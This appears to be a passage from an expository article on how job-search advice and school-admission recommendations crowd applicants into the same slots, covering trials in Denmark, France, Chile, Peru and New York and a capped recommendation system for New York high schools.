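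In the first stage, the researchers divided Denmark's 98 municipalities into groups: nobody got advice in ten, each person had a 60% chance of getting it in 44, and each had a 90% chance in the other 44. People often look for work across municipal borders, so the researchers measured treatment intensity over a person's own municipality and all those bordering it. This intensity ranged from 10% to 91%.

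The advice seemed to have little effect in an ordinary comparison that ignored intensity. No form of advice changed the share of people who found a job. Over the following year, vacancy information raised earnings by 1.9% and hours worked by 2.2%. An early gain from the recommendations faded, and the combined advice had no detectable effect.

Splitting the regions by intensity changed the result. The table shows the difference in twelve-month earnings between advised and unadvised people in the same kind of region, calculated from the study's estimates and rounded. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

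| Share of job seekers advised | Recommended occupations | Vacancy information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | +12,700 | +12,400 | +11,400 |
| 50% to 75% | +1,200 | +3,000 | +100 |
| Over 75% | −2,000 | −700 | −900 |

In regions where at most half of job seekers got advice, recommendations and vacancy information each raised earnings and hours by 8.5% to 9.5%. Combining the two raised them slightly less, perhaps because recommendations led people to search more broadly and vacancy information led them to search more narrowly. Only vacancy information helped in regions where more than half and up to 75% of job seekers got advice, and no advice helped where the share was above 75%.

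These figures are from the January 2023 draft. In an undated summary for IZA World of Labor, the same four researchers more cautiously put the gain in low-intensity regions at "more than 5%" and again report no gain above 75%.

Job seekers who received no advice were not harmed when more of their neighbours received it. If anything, their earnings were 0.5% higher when the share of their neighbours with advice was ten percentage points higher, though an association of that size could be due to chance.

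The researchers also fitted a straight-line version of Y(*t*, *s*), which allows a rough estimate of full rollout:

Y(*t*, *s*) = *c* + α*t* + γ*s* + δ*ts*.

Here *c* is the outcome when nobody gets advice, α is the direct effect of advice when nobody else gets it, γ is the spillover on unadvised people at full intensity, and γ + δ is the spillover on advised people. For the recommendations, α is 18,412 kroner, γ is 7,915 and δ is −26,198. The effect of full rollout is their sum, 129 kroner a year, or about 0.1% of average earnings. The sum is about 1,100 kroner for vacancy information and 2,200 for the combined advice.

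That near-zero result is less certain than it looks, because anything unusual about the ten municipalities without advice would affect it. A region made up only of 60% and 90% municipalities cannot average below 50%, so the advised people behind the large gains in low-intensity regions must nearly all have lived next to one of those ten.

The researchers tested for such differences using people who had received benefits in March 2018, a year before the trial, whose earnings should be unrelated to intensities assigned later. On the straight-line estimate, those people earned 6,709 kroner less at full intensity than at zero. Chance could easily produce such a gap, but if the regions did differ by that much, correcting for it would raise the estimated gain from full rollout from zero to nearly 5%. Comparisons within a region avoid this problem because advised and unadvised people share a local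 economy. It is therefore well established that advised people lose their advantage as intensity rises, but less certain that advising everyone achieves nothing.

### What the applications show

Danish benefit recipients have to register their job applications, so the researchers could see where people applied. The advice changed this only slightly. Over the first four weeks, the share of applications going to recommended occupations was 26.5% in the control group and 0.6 percentage points higher among people who saw the recommendations. Vacancy information instead raised the share going to occupations already on people's profiles by 0.8 points. In all the advised groups, people applied to occupations that had 7% to 8% more vacancies per job seeker before the trial.

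An earnings gain of 8% or more is surprisingly large for such small shifts. Recipients need to register only about two applications a week, so the records may miss much of what changed.

Altmann and colleagues checked for crowding by calculating the number of applications per vacancy in the occupations to which each person applied. When few others had advice, people who saw recommendations applied to occupations with about half as many applications per vacancy as the control group's. That advantage shrank as intensity rose and disappeared at about 64% on the fitted line. The researchers conclude that advised people with similar profiles competed with one another.

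The estimates support this only in part. Between zero and full intensity, applications per vacancy rise by about 20% for people who saw recommendations, though this could be chance, and fall by about 60% for those who didn't. Most of the change is therefore reduced competition among the unadvised rather than increased competition among the advised. Over twelve months the differences were smaller and mostly insignificant. The researchers suggest that people may have encountered the competition and looked elsewhere, which would be the kind of self-correction Palacio-Vera attributes to "hermits".

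The earnings data are stronger evidence of crowding than the application data. A sharper test would need data on applications to individual vacancies, but the Danish records list only the occupation.

### Why untreated people lost out in France

The French trial tested personal counselling for young graduates who had not found stable work. According to J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, the labour ministry began paying private agencies to provide it in 2007, and nearly 30,000 graduates took part in the evaluation. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013, *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*) randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible graduates to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and then randomly chose which graduates would receive the offer.

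After eight months, graduates assigned to counselling were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The gains did not last, and they came partly from jobs that eligible graduates without counselling would otherwise have got. This displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where graduates competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

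The most likely reason the losers differ is that the two kinds of help changed different things. Counselling makes a person a stronger or more persistent candidate for jobs that similar graduates also want, so those without a counsellor become less likely to get them, as in the example with 40 jobs. Recommending an occupation moves a person from competing for one set of jobs to competing for another. People still applying for the first set have fewer rivals, while those who switch compete with everyone else who got the same recommendation.

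Vacancy information fits this explanation less well. It led people to concentrate on occupations already on their profiles, where unadvised people with similar profiles were presumably also looking, so some harm to the unadvised would be unsurprising. The Danish trial cannot show whether this harm occurred, because its measure of intensity combines all forms of advice, and any benefit to unadvised people from the recommendations could have hidden displacement by the vacancy information. The trials also covered different groups. The French trial was limited to educated young people who had struggled to find stable work, while the Danish trial included all benefit recipients.

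### Other trials of occupational advice

The idea of recommending occupations from labour market records owes much to Belot, Kircher and Muller's *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019). They invited job seekers to a computer room for twelve weekly sessions of real job search. Half searched by their own criteria, and the other half were also shown related occupations and the vacancies in them. The advice led people to consider a broader set of jobs and brought them more interviews. A case study by What Works Growth adds that the effects were stronger for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for more than two and a half months. The estimated effect on finding a job was negative, but the sample was too small to conclude much from it.

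*Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, found effects on employment itself. Feeding suggestions directly into long-term unemployed people's search queries made these job seekers more likely to find a stable job and to reach a set level of total earnings. They also found more jobs in the recommended occupations. The Danish results partly agree. In low-intensity regions, recommendations increased hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for everyone else.

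Results for a broader population are more mixed. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, ran an experiment with 52,465 people registered with the French public employment service. They used survey data to predict who was too pessimistic about finding work. Among people not predicted to be too pessimistic, recommending an occupation raised applications to posted vacancies by 11% and applications to the suggested occupations by 21%, but it did not raise the share in work a year later. Crowding could explain this, and so could people applying for jobs they were poorly suited to.

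Pessimists sent more unsolicited applications to firms but did not apply more to the suggested occupations. The share who found work within a year was 1.8 percentage points higher, a result at the edge of statistical significance. A message urging pessimists to search harder and aim for better pay raised the share in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 40.7%.

From this, the three economists estimate that the message put about 200 more people in work among the roughly 6,800 pessimists assigned to receive it. They apply 2.9 percentage points, the effect on those who had been searching least, to the whole group. Using the group's own average effect of 2.2 points would give about 150. Both figures are right only if nobody else would have taken those jobs. That assumption failed in the earlier French trial, and a message that makes people search harder for the same kind of work resembles the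 counselling tested there.

### Showing applicants how many others have applied

If the problem is that job seekers cannot see how many others have applied for a vacancy, a job site could tell them. Gee (2019) and Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021) studied the effects of doing so. Altmann and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that workers often change their search in response to such simple information. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton state their main finding in their title, "Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search".

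An applicant count shows roughly how many people are heading for the same slot, which the tools described so far leave out. Whether it relieves congestion depends on how people interpret it. Someone who sees 200 applicants may look for a vacancy with fewer, or may conclude that the job must be good and apply. The count also goes out of date as soon as people act on it. If a thousand people see a vacancy with three applicants on the same morning, the count will have risen by the afternoon.

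Even if job seekers responded perfectly to the counts, that alone would not show that more people find work, because changing where people apply may not change how many are hired. Testing that would again require some markets where everyone sees the counts and others where nobody does. A service can also hide the counts and spread its recommendations over more vacancies.

### New matches or the same jobs for different people

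The example with 40 jobs assumed that employers fill every vacancy whatever job seekers do. Defenders of search advice can reasonably reply that some vacancies stay open because suitable people never think of applying. Advice that sends people to those vacancies creates matches that would not have happened otherwise.

Suppose 100 unemployed clerks all apply for 30 clerical jobs, while 10 logistics jobs that they could do stay empty. Each clerk has a 30% chance of finding work. If the employment service then recommends logistics to all 100 and half follow the advice, 50 clerks apply for each type of job, all 40 jobs are filled, and the average chance rises to 40%.

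An ordinary trial could miss this gain. If the service advises only half of the clerks, 25 apply for the 10 logistics jobs and the other 75 for the 30 clerical jobs, which gives everyone a 40% chance of getting a job. Advised and unadvised clerks do equally well, so researchers would report no effect, even though ten more people are in work. The lack of a gap in Denmark's high-intensity regions therefore doesn't prove that the advice was useless there. To find out, researchers have to compare everyone in those regions with people in regions without advice.

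Under the linear estimates for the recommendations, average earnings across all job seekers, advised or not, are highest when about half get advice, at about 6,600 kroner (4.5%) more than with no advice. This suggests that the advice did more than move jobs from one person to another, and it agrees with the researchers' view that a service should advise only some of the unemployed. But about 4,000 of the 6,600 kroner depends on γ, the least certain of the three estimates, which enters the fitted earnings of both advised and unadvised people.

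The Danish figures also leave out many competitors, because the trial followed only people who were drawing benefits on one particular day. School leavers, workers changing jobs and people who became unemployed after that day apply for the same vacancies. If the trial reduced their chances of being hired, the gain in the sample would overstate the gain to the country.

There is little evidence from the employers' side. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. The platform directed more recommendations towards employers with unfilled shifts in Aomori prefecture and left its system unchanged in nearby Iwate. Over the month from 12 January 2026, matches rose in Aomori relative to Iwate, but the share of posted slots that were filled did not measurably change. The researchers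 think a month was too short, because workers on Timee first save employers to a list and hear about shifts later. Because the trial compared only two prefectures, a local event that month could also explain the difference in matches.

To tell whether advice creates new matches or only changes who gets each job, researchers would need the total number of hires in each market, including hires of people outside the trial. If advice only redistributes jobs, that total will be the same at every treatment intensity. Researchers would also need to know what happened to each vacancy. A hire for a job that had been open for weeks with no suitable applicant is probably a new match, while a hire from among fifty good applicants probably displaced someone. If advice creates new matches, employers should fill more vacancies or fill them sooner. Wages and how long people stay in the job also matter, because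 advice can help people find work that suits them better without changing the number of hires.

Denmark has some of these data, since the employment service's database holds over 90% of the vacancies listed in the country. It has also run a second trial, registered as *The more, the better?* (Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon, 2024). The trial was due to run from June 2024 to June 2025 with about 80,000 job seekers, with plans to add people who became unemployed in its first six months. It gives advice to 30% of job seekers in some municipalities and 75% in others. As of December 2024 the registry listed no results. The design should show whether the advantage of having advice shrinks again as more people get it. But no municipality gives advice to everyone or to no one, so comparing full rollout with no advice would still require extrapolating in both directions.

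## Competition for school seats when families act on admission chances

School systems that assign seats centrally can tell each family how likely a school is to admit their child. Unlike the occupational advice in Denmark, such a forecast accounts for competing applicants, but only last year's or those who have applied so far. If enough families act on the forecast, the competition changes and the forecast may no longer hold.

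### How an admission chance is computed

At the end of deferred acceptance, every oversubscribed programme has a cut-off, the rank or score of the last applicant it admitted. Each applicant gets the first programme on their list whose cut-off they clear. An offer likelihood is the chance of clearing a future cut-off, so the forecaster has to estimate that cut-off.

Chile's universities admit students by score, and each programme weights exam results and school grades differently. Analysts can estimate the range of possible cut-offs by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new pool of applicants at random from the real one, with repeats, and rerunning the match. If a student with 640 points clears a programme's cut-off in 930 of 1,000 runs, the student's estimated chance of an offer is 93%.

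Many schools instead use priorities and a lottery. Suppose a school with 60 seats gives priority to siblings of current pupils, and last year 20 siblings and 80 other children wanted a seat. The siblings took 20 seats, leaving 40 for the other 80 children, so each of them had a 50% chance. If 30 siblings and 80 other children want a seat this year, that chance falls to 37.5%. Children who get into a school higher on their lists don't count towards these totals, so a change in demand at another school can also change a child's chance at this one.

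Families also need to know their non-placement risk, the chance that every school on the list turns the child down. With offer likelihoods of 50%, 40% and 30%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% if the three outcomes are independent. If all three schools use the same lottery number, a child whose number is too poor for the first school will also miss the other two, so the risk is 50%.

A family's chances of admission depend on which schools other families list. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) studies platforms in Chile and New Haven that therefore estimated these chances by combining data from earlier years with the applications already submitted in the current round.

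Forecasts go out of date when applicants, seats or rules change. In 2023, Chile moved its university admission scores from a 210–850 scale to a 100–1,000 scale, which made earlier cut-offs useless as a guide. The government instead showed provisional cut-offs based on early applications, according to Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*. Chiang and colleagues found that even without such an abrupt change, a simulator of New York's match that was 98% accurate for one year was only 89% accurate for the next.

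### A safe programme that fills up

Suppose a programme has 50 seats. Last year it had 40 qualified applicants and admitted them all, so this year the portal shows every qualified applicant a forecast that admission is almost certain. The forecast remains accurate if up to ten more families apply. But if 40 families apply as before and a recommender steers 30 more to the programme, 70 children compete for 50 seats, and the programme's ranking method determines which 20 are rejected.

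| How the programme ranks applicants | Chance for the original 40 | Chance for the 30 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 71% | 71% |
| Original 40 first, for example because they live nearby | 100% | 33% |
| Newcomers first, for example because they have better grades | 50% | 100% |

The forecast fails even though the programme fills ten seats that would otherwise have stayed empty. If the 30 newcomers would have had no school place at all, the number of unplaced children falls from 30 to 20. But families who relied on the forecast face a new risk, because a family that thinks admission is almost certain has little reason to list a fallback school. A refused child who does have a fallback may take a seat there from another child.

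The outcome also depends on how many families follow the recommendation. If only a third of the 30 newcomers do, 50 children apply and all get in. In simulations of New York's match, Chiang and colleagues recommended every nearby, high-performing programme where a pupil had a "High" offer likelihood. When more pupils followed the recommendations, these programmes admitted a much smaller share of the pupils who had started with an admission chance of at least 99%. The pupils with the fewest such programmes nearby fared worst.

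### Warnings for families with risky lists

Chile has warned families nationwide about risky school applications since 2017. In a survey of 48,929 applicants, Arteaga and colleagues found that families at some risk of not being placed overestimated their chances of placement by 32 percentage points on average. When asked why they had not listed more schools, 35% of applicants said they expected to get into one already on their list. Few knew much about the alternatives, with only 17% saying they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well.

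The platform showed a pop-up to anyone whose predicted risk of not being placed was at least 30%, and the authorities also sent text messages. Because of this threshold, researchers could use a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A family with a 31% risk is much like one with a 29% risk, but only the first gets a warning.

The warning led 21.6% of applicants near the threshold to add schools. Their risk fell by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Averaged over everyone warned at the threshold, including those who added none, the fall was about 3.3 points. Those who responded also enrolled in schools that raised pupils' test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. Messages that encouraged families to add schools but didn't mention their risk had no effect.

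In 2020, New Haven began emailing families warnings with a link to a simulator where they could try different lists. Of the applicants near the threshold, 11.4% lengthened their lists, and their risk fell by 45%.

These comparisons measure only the direct effect of a warning, so they would show the same benefit even if every extra placement had taken a seat from an unwarned child. That is unlikely, because most of the extra placements were at schools with spare seats.

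Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating at Scale*, tested similar warnings in Tacna, Peru, and Manta, Ecuador, where governments were piloting centralised school choice. About 2,000 applicants took part in the trial in Manta in 2021, and about 2,850 in Tacna over two years. Everyone in the trial got a warning, and the researchers randomly varied what came with it:

- The first group received only general advice to add more schools.
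- The second received a personal list of ten schools.
- In 2021, the third received the same kind of list with information on each school's popularity and congestion. In 2022, it received a list of only three schools.

In Tacna, the lists of suggested schools raised the share of applicants who added one of those schools by 52% to 120%, depending on the year and the version. Information on popularity and congestion made no further difference. Neilson (2026), who worked on the study, said in *AI Supported Digital School Choice*, a public lecture in Prague, that the risk of non-placement in Peru fell by 8 to 12 percentage points.

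The effects in Manta were marginal at best. Families there did not get the separate WhatsApp warning sent in Tacna, which the researchers consider the most likely reason. They also had fewer schools nearby and had not been able to choose a school before. Their initial lists averaged 1.8 schools, compared with 3.1 in Tacna.

### Alerts for university applicants

Larroucau and colleagues tested similar alerts in Chile's 2022 university admissions. Everyone who applied in the first two days of the five-day window received a link to a personal website and could revise their list before the deadline. About 30,000 opened the link. All saw general information about the programmes they had listed. One randomly chosen group saw only this, a second also saw past cut-offs, a third saw cut-offs and personal alerts, and a fourth saw recommended subjects.

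The alerts advised applicants to add safer programmes if they had less than a 99% chance of getting any place, and encouraged those who were almost certain to get their first choice to consider more ambitious ones.

Cut-offs measurably improved placements only when combined with alerts. Among applicants whose first list would have left them without a place, the share who got one was 44% higher with cut-offs and alerts than with neither. Among applicants who already had a place, the share who moved up to a programme they preferred was 20% higher. These are large relative gains on small numbers, as the table shows. They are also uncertain, because after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers report that gains this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the alerts did nothing.

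The trial displaced few applicants. The researchers reran the match as if the applicants who saw cut-offs or alerts had kept their original lists. The changes to those lists had left fewer than 0.5% of the comparison group worse off, along with 206 applicants outside the trial. About 20% of the 147,056 seats at Chile's universities were unfilled. The applicants who benefited were spread over 910 programmes, and the median programme took one of them.

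To estimate the effect of a wider rollout, the researchers filled simulated markets with copies of real applicants. They copied applicants who had seen only general information in one version and applicants who had seen the alerts in the other.

| Outcome | Trial, without alerts | Trial, gain from alerts | Simulation, without alerts | Simulation, gain from alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a place who got one | 2.8% | 1.2 points | 3.2% | 0.5 points |
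| Applicants with a place who got a preferred one | 3.3% | 0.6 points | 3.7% | 0.4 points |

The researchers attribute the smaller gains to congestion. They add that copying the same lists many times may exaggerate the congestion, because real applicants' choices vary more.

The government introduced the websites nationally in 2023, and the researchers evaluated them by sending a WhatsApp reminder to randomly chosen applicants. For applicants without a place who opened their site because of the reminder, doing so roughly doubled the chance of getting one. Opening the site helped in Chile even though everyone in the target group had access, whereas advised job seekers in Denmark lost their advantage once most of their neighbours had advice. Because every region had the websites, the researchers could not tell whether people who never opened theirs lost seats to those who did.

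### What happens when whole markets get advice

Several studies predict serious congestion. Peng and colleagues (2026), whose work Chiang and colleagues summarise, looked for changes to New York pupils' lists that would have got each pupil into a better programme at least as close to home. Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils were especially likely to have missed such a programme. Each change works if only one pupil makes it, because the cut-offs stay the same. When many simulated pupils made their best changes at once, many ended up with no match.

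In a trial in Mexico City, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana (2023) gave prospective high school students feedback on their academic performance to help them choose schools that suited their ability. They then used the results to model a full rollout. According to Larroucau and colleagues, oversubscription partly cancelled out the benefits in the model. Chiang and colleagues add that oversubscription could also harm equity.

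Allende, Gallego and Neilson (2019) found a similar result for advice about school quality. In their Chilean trial, families who saw a short video and a personal report card chose better schools, and their children later scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests. In a model of the whole market, limited seats reduced the gains from families' choices, although schools also had more reason to improve.

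The best evidence against serious congestion comes from an experiment with 379,460 applicants to Chilean schools. Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, used an algorithm to group applicants into local markets by their homes and nearby schools, then randomly chose which markets got personalised advice. Families in those markets received admission probabilities and a list of schools within two kilometres by email and WhatsApp, while the other families got only a general report. In a separate small trial, the researchers kept advised families at least half a kilometre apart so that few close neighbours would react at once.

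The share of children left without a place fell in the advised markets compared with the others. This comparison covers entire markets, so it includes any losses among families who did not respond to the advice. The researchers detected no harmful congestion or harm to untreated neighbours. The small trial modestly overstated the fall in risk, which is what mild congestion would produce. The advice helped each family a little less when the neighbours had it too.

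The project is still in progress, and its published summary gives neither effect sizes nor the number of markets. The experiment's precision depends more on the number of markets than on the number of applicants, so without that figure it is unclear how small a harm the researchers could have detected. Tests by independent teams would also help, because Neilson is a co-author of the Chilean and Peruvian trials described here and founded ConsiliumBots, a company that works on school assignment for Chile's education ministry.

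The result seems to conflict with Neilson's 2026 review of ten years of centralised admissions in Chile. Chiang and colleagues cite that review, without giving figures, as evidence of congestion from such tools. In the Prague lecture, which covers the same decade, Neilson reports benefits from the tools and does not mention congestion.

Both findings could be correct if they concern different outcomes. In the example with 50 seats, the programme refuses 20 applicants where it used to refuse none, while the number of unplaced children can fall from 30 to 20. A study of popular schools would then find congestion even though fewer children went unplaced. The tools also differ, since Chile has used risk warnings, suggested schools and a search site, while the market-level experiment tested a single package of advice. Congestion caused by one tool may not appear in a trial of another.

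### Whether safe choices spread applicants out

Differences in the kind of advice might also explain the conflict. Telling people to add safe schools could spread them over many schools with room, while telling them which schools are best could send them all to the same few. Larroucau and colleagues argue similarly, contrasting their personalised alerts with information about school quality. The evidence from Chile fits this explanation, since the warnings moved children to schools with spare seats and the university alerts spread applicants over hundreds of programmes.

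Advice that is safe for each person can still send many applicants to the same programmes. The programme with 50 seats was a safe choice for any one of the 30 newcomers. New York's simulated recommendations included only programmes with a "High" offer likelihood, but they caused severe congestion because the programmes also had to be nearby and high-performing.

Ambitious advice does not always cause more crowding than safe advice. In the scale-up simulation, about 56% of the gain from moving up to a preferred university programme remained, compared with 44% of the gain in first-time placements. If ambitious advice always caused more crowding, the gain from moving up should have shrunk more. The estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference, but they do not suggest that safe advice holds up better at scale.

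A better predictor is how many people the advice moves towards each programme relative to its empty seats. By that measure, Chile's universities were well placed to take the extra applicants, but New York's most sought-after programmes were not.

Low adoption could also explain much of the difference between the studies, because advice that few people follow causes little congestion even if it sends them all to the same schools. About a fifth of Chilean families near the threshold responded to warnings, whereas many pupils changed their lists at once in the New York simulation by Peng and colleagues. *The Promise and Limits of Digital Nudges* (2025) reports that a trial of recommendations ranked by school quality in Recife, Brazil, had little overall effect. Only 14% to 24% of families engaged with the recommendations, though those who did were more likely to choose higher-performing schools.

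The studies also used different methods. Those that predict serious congestion rely on simulations or models, while those that find little congestion mostly observed real applicants, who may notice crowding and adjust. None randomly assigned markets to receive safe or ambitious advice, which would separate the effect of the advice from these other differences.

### When publishing seat numbers makes families worse off

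When families misjudge the competition, telling them how scarce seats are can backfire, as Escobar and Montes (2025) show in *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets*. In their model, families list only schools they have inspected, and each inspection takes time and effort. All schools have the same number of seats, and each ranks applicants by its own lottery.

Let *S* be the number of seats per child, which is at most 1. If every family inspects and lists *n* schools, an applicant's chance *p* of refusal at any one of them satisfies

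*p*ⁿ = 1 − *S*.

The left side is the chance that all *n* schools refuse a child. It always equals 1 − *S*, because longer lists create no new seats. With 80 seats per 100 children, 20 children go without a place whether everyone lists one school or two, but the chance of refusal at each school rises from 20% with one school listed to about 45% with two.

However, a longer list does improve a single family's odds. Suppose a school's benefit to a child is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and each inspection reduces the family's net benefit by 17 points. The table gives a family's expected net benefit when there are 80 seats per 100 children.

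| | This family inspects one school | This family inspects two schools |
|---|---|---|
| Other families inspect one | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Other families inspect two | 10.6 | 11.1 |

Each family does better by inspecting two schools, whatever the others do. But when they all inspect two, each gets 11.1 points, compared with 23.0 when they all inspect one. The second inspection helps families find schools that suit them better, but not by enough to make up for the effort it takes. Limiting the number of schools each family can list can therefore make everyone better off.

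Now suppose seats are short one year in ten, and the other nine years have a seat for every child. In those nine years, one inspection yields 33.0 points and two yield 32.7, so families stop at one. If the authority publishes the number of seats each year, families inspect two schools in the short year, and the long-run average is 30.8 points. If it publishes nothing, a shortage is too unlikely to justify a second inspection, and the average is 32.0. Escobar and Montes prove that fully disclosing seat numbers is never the best policy in their model.

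In the model, telling each family which school it would like most reduces congestion, because the family then has less reason to keep searching. Naming schools that a family would put at the bottom of its list makes congestion worse. The model assumes that families' tastes are independent, so their favourites are spread across all the schools. If most families had the same favourite, naming it would not spread them out, so the first result does not rule out the worry about sending everyone to the best schools.

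The argument depends on families searching more when they expect tougher competition. Escobar and Montes cite the Chilean warnings as evidence that they do, although information on congestion made no difference in Tacna. Their central result also requires that the schools families discover are oversubscribed. When extra searching leads children to empty seats, as it mostly did in Chile, it can relieve pressure elsewhere. Escobar and Montes expect those gains to run out as warnings reach more families and the spare seats fill.

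## Limiting how many people are sent to each slot

A recommender can prevent some congestion by recommending each slot to fewer people. Choosing the number is hard because most people ignore recommendations and nobody knows in advance how many will follow them. For the 2025–26 admissions cycle, Chiang and colleagues built a system with New York City Public Schools that caps the number of pupils to whom it recommends each high school programme. Researchers in France and Belgium have worked on the same problem for jobs, mostly by spreading recommendations over vacancies or employers without fixing a cap in advance.

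### Which pupils can get which recommendations

The city wanted more pupils from certain middle schools to reach its best-performing high schools. These middle schools supplied a third of the city's new high school pupils but only 11.5% of those at high-performing schools. Many of their pupils could have got in, since more than half had a "High" offer likelihood at one or more suitable programmes within 45 minutes of home.

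The system recommends a programme to a pupil only if four conditions hold:

- The pupil attends one of the target middle schools, and that school sent less than 2% of its pupils to the programme in the previous cycle.
- The programme belongs to a high school with a graduation rate of at least 95% and sufficiently high ratings for college readiness and safety.
- The pupil has a "High" offer likelihood there.
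- The journey from home takes no more than 45 minutes.

In the 2024–25 data, about 11,500 pupils qualified for at least one of 56 programmes. Earlier projects in New York had given every pupil at a middle school the same list. When Chiang and colleagues simulated that approach with 20% of pupils following the advice, 41 of the 56 programmes refused more than half of the applicants sent to them. Recommending a programme only to pupils with a "High" offer likelihood reduced that number to five, before any caps were applied.

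### How the system sets the caps

The caps come from a simulation on the previous year's applications, for which the city knows every pupil's list and every programme's ranking rules:

1. Set each cap so high that every eligible pupil gets every possible recommendation.
2. Allocate the recommendations, and assume that a fixed share of the recipients add one recommended programme, picked at random, to the top of their lists.
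3. Rerun deferred acceptance, the city's matching procedure, on the altered lists. For each programme, calculate the share of applicants with a "High" offer likelihood who get in, leaving out those who got into a programme higher on their lists.
4. Wherever that share is below a target, lower the cap. Allocate the recommendations again and repeat until every programme meets the target.

The version used in practice also raises a cap again if the programme turns out to have room. Calculating caps for 56 programmes took about 24 hours.

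The target was 80% in the published simulations and 95% in the real deployment. Both are below the 99% that the city quotes to families, so even a programme that meets its target may refuse more "High" applicants than the label implies.

The cap on recommendations depends heavily on the assumed adoption rate, the share of families who follow a recommendation. Suppose the programme in the earlier example, with 50 seats and 40 qualified applicants, must admit 95% of everyone who applies. It then has room for about 12 more applicants. The cap is 63 recommendations if 20% of families follow them, 31 if 40% do, and 12 if everyone does. If the system assumes 20% and sends 63 recommendations, but 40% of families follow them, about 65 pupils compete for the 50 seats and only 77% get in. If it assumes 40% and sends 31, but only 20% follow them, it gains six applicants and four seats stay empty. Chiang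 and colleagues found the same trade-off between rejected applicants and empty seats when they simulated wrong guesses about adoption in the New York match.

### Sharing out the recommendations

Once the caps are fixed, the system has to decide which pupils get the recommendations. Write *k*ᵢ for the number of recommendations that pupil *i* receives and *C*ⱼ for the cap of programme *j*. Let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if the system recommends programme *j* to pupil *i*, which it may do only for eligible pairs. The problem is to

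maximise Σᵢ √*k*ᵢ

subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *C*ⱼ for every programme.

Because the square root is concave, each further recommendation to the same pupil adds less to the score than the one before. Suppose two pupils, Dana and Eli, are eligible for the same two programmes, each with a cap of one. Giving each pupil one recommendation scores √1 + √1 = 2, while giving both to Dana scores √2 + √0 ≈ 1.41. A system that only counted recommendations would score both allocations as 2 and might choose either.

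The concave objective also favours pupils with few options. If Eli qualifies for only one of the programmes, the best allocation recommends that one to Eli and the other to Dana. Chiang and colleagues prove that any increasing, strictly concave function leads to the same set of best allocations as the square root. These allocations reach as many pupils as possible before giving anyone a second recommendation.

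### What the method guarantees

Let *L* be the target admission rate. The main theorem states that the expected number of matches is at least *L* times the highest number that any allocation within safe caps could achieve. Caps are safe if every programme meets its target when the system allocates recommendations under them. With *L* at 0.95, the method therefore loses at most 5% of the achievable matches. The argument has three steps:

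1. Each pupil who follows a recommendation can produce at most one match, so the number of matches cannot exceed the number of pupils who follow one.
2. If the caps are safe, at least a share *L* of those pupils get in.
3. The concave objective maximises the expected number of pupils who follow a recommendation, because a first recommendation persuades more people than a second one to the same person.

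The theorem assumes that each extra recommendation makes a pupil more likely to follow one, but by less than the one before. A pupil who follows a recommendation is assumed always to put the chosen programme at the top of the list. The theorem also assumes that pupils never apply to a suitable programme without a recommendation, that every programme meets its target when the system recommends nothing, and that raising one programme's cap never relieves congestion there or worsens it elsewhere.

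Some of these assumptions fail in practice. In the trial described below, some pupils who got no recommendations still applied to programmes that the system would have recommended. A pupil who loses a seat at one programme also moves on to the next on their list and may take someone else's seat there, which could worsen congestion at a programme whose cap has not changed. The theorem also assumes that the safety check is exact, but the working system checks each cap using one random simulation at a time. The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose this design, but it does not guarantee a particular admission rate in a real match.

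### Results in simulation

Chiang and colleagues compared three ways of allocating recommendations on the 2024–25 data, with 20% of recipients following a recommendation. The match rate is the share of pupils admitted to a recommended programme, among those who listed it and were not admitted to any programme higher on their list.

| Method | Recommendations | Pupils who get any | Match rate | Matches to a recommended programme |
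|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps and concave objective | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The full method produced 147 more matches than the uncapped one while making about 10,000 fewer recommendations. It also cut the number of pupils refused by a recommended programme from about 680 to about 220. Caps alone gave the highest match rate but the fewest matches, because they left more pupils without any recommendation.

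Part of the advantage of spreading recommendations comes from the simulation's assumption that pupils have the same 20% chance of following a recommendation whether they get one or five. If pupils were more likely to follow a recommendation from a longer list in practice, the concave objective would have a smaller advantage over caps alone.

At 50% adoption, caps no longer increase the number of matches. The full method produced 2,515 matches, slightly fewer than the 2,589 without caps. But 80% of the pupils who effectively applied got in under the full method, compared with 45% without caps, so about 2,500 fewer were refused. For a school district that tells families their chances, reducing refusals is a stronger argument for caps than increasing matches.

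Without caps, at 20% adoption, only 51.6% of pupils with a single eligible programme got into it, compared with 91.3% of those with five or more. For example, Bronx Latin, the only eligible school in the Bronx, was the sole option for 1,304 pupils. An uncapped system would recommend it to all of them, and about 260 would apply because of the recommendation alone. Pupils with several options did better because they spread their applications over several programmes.

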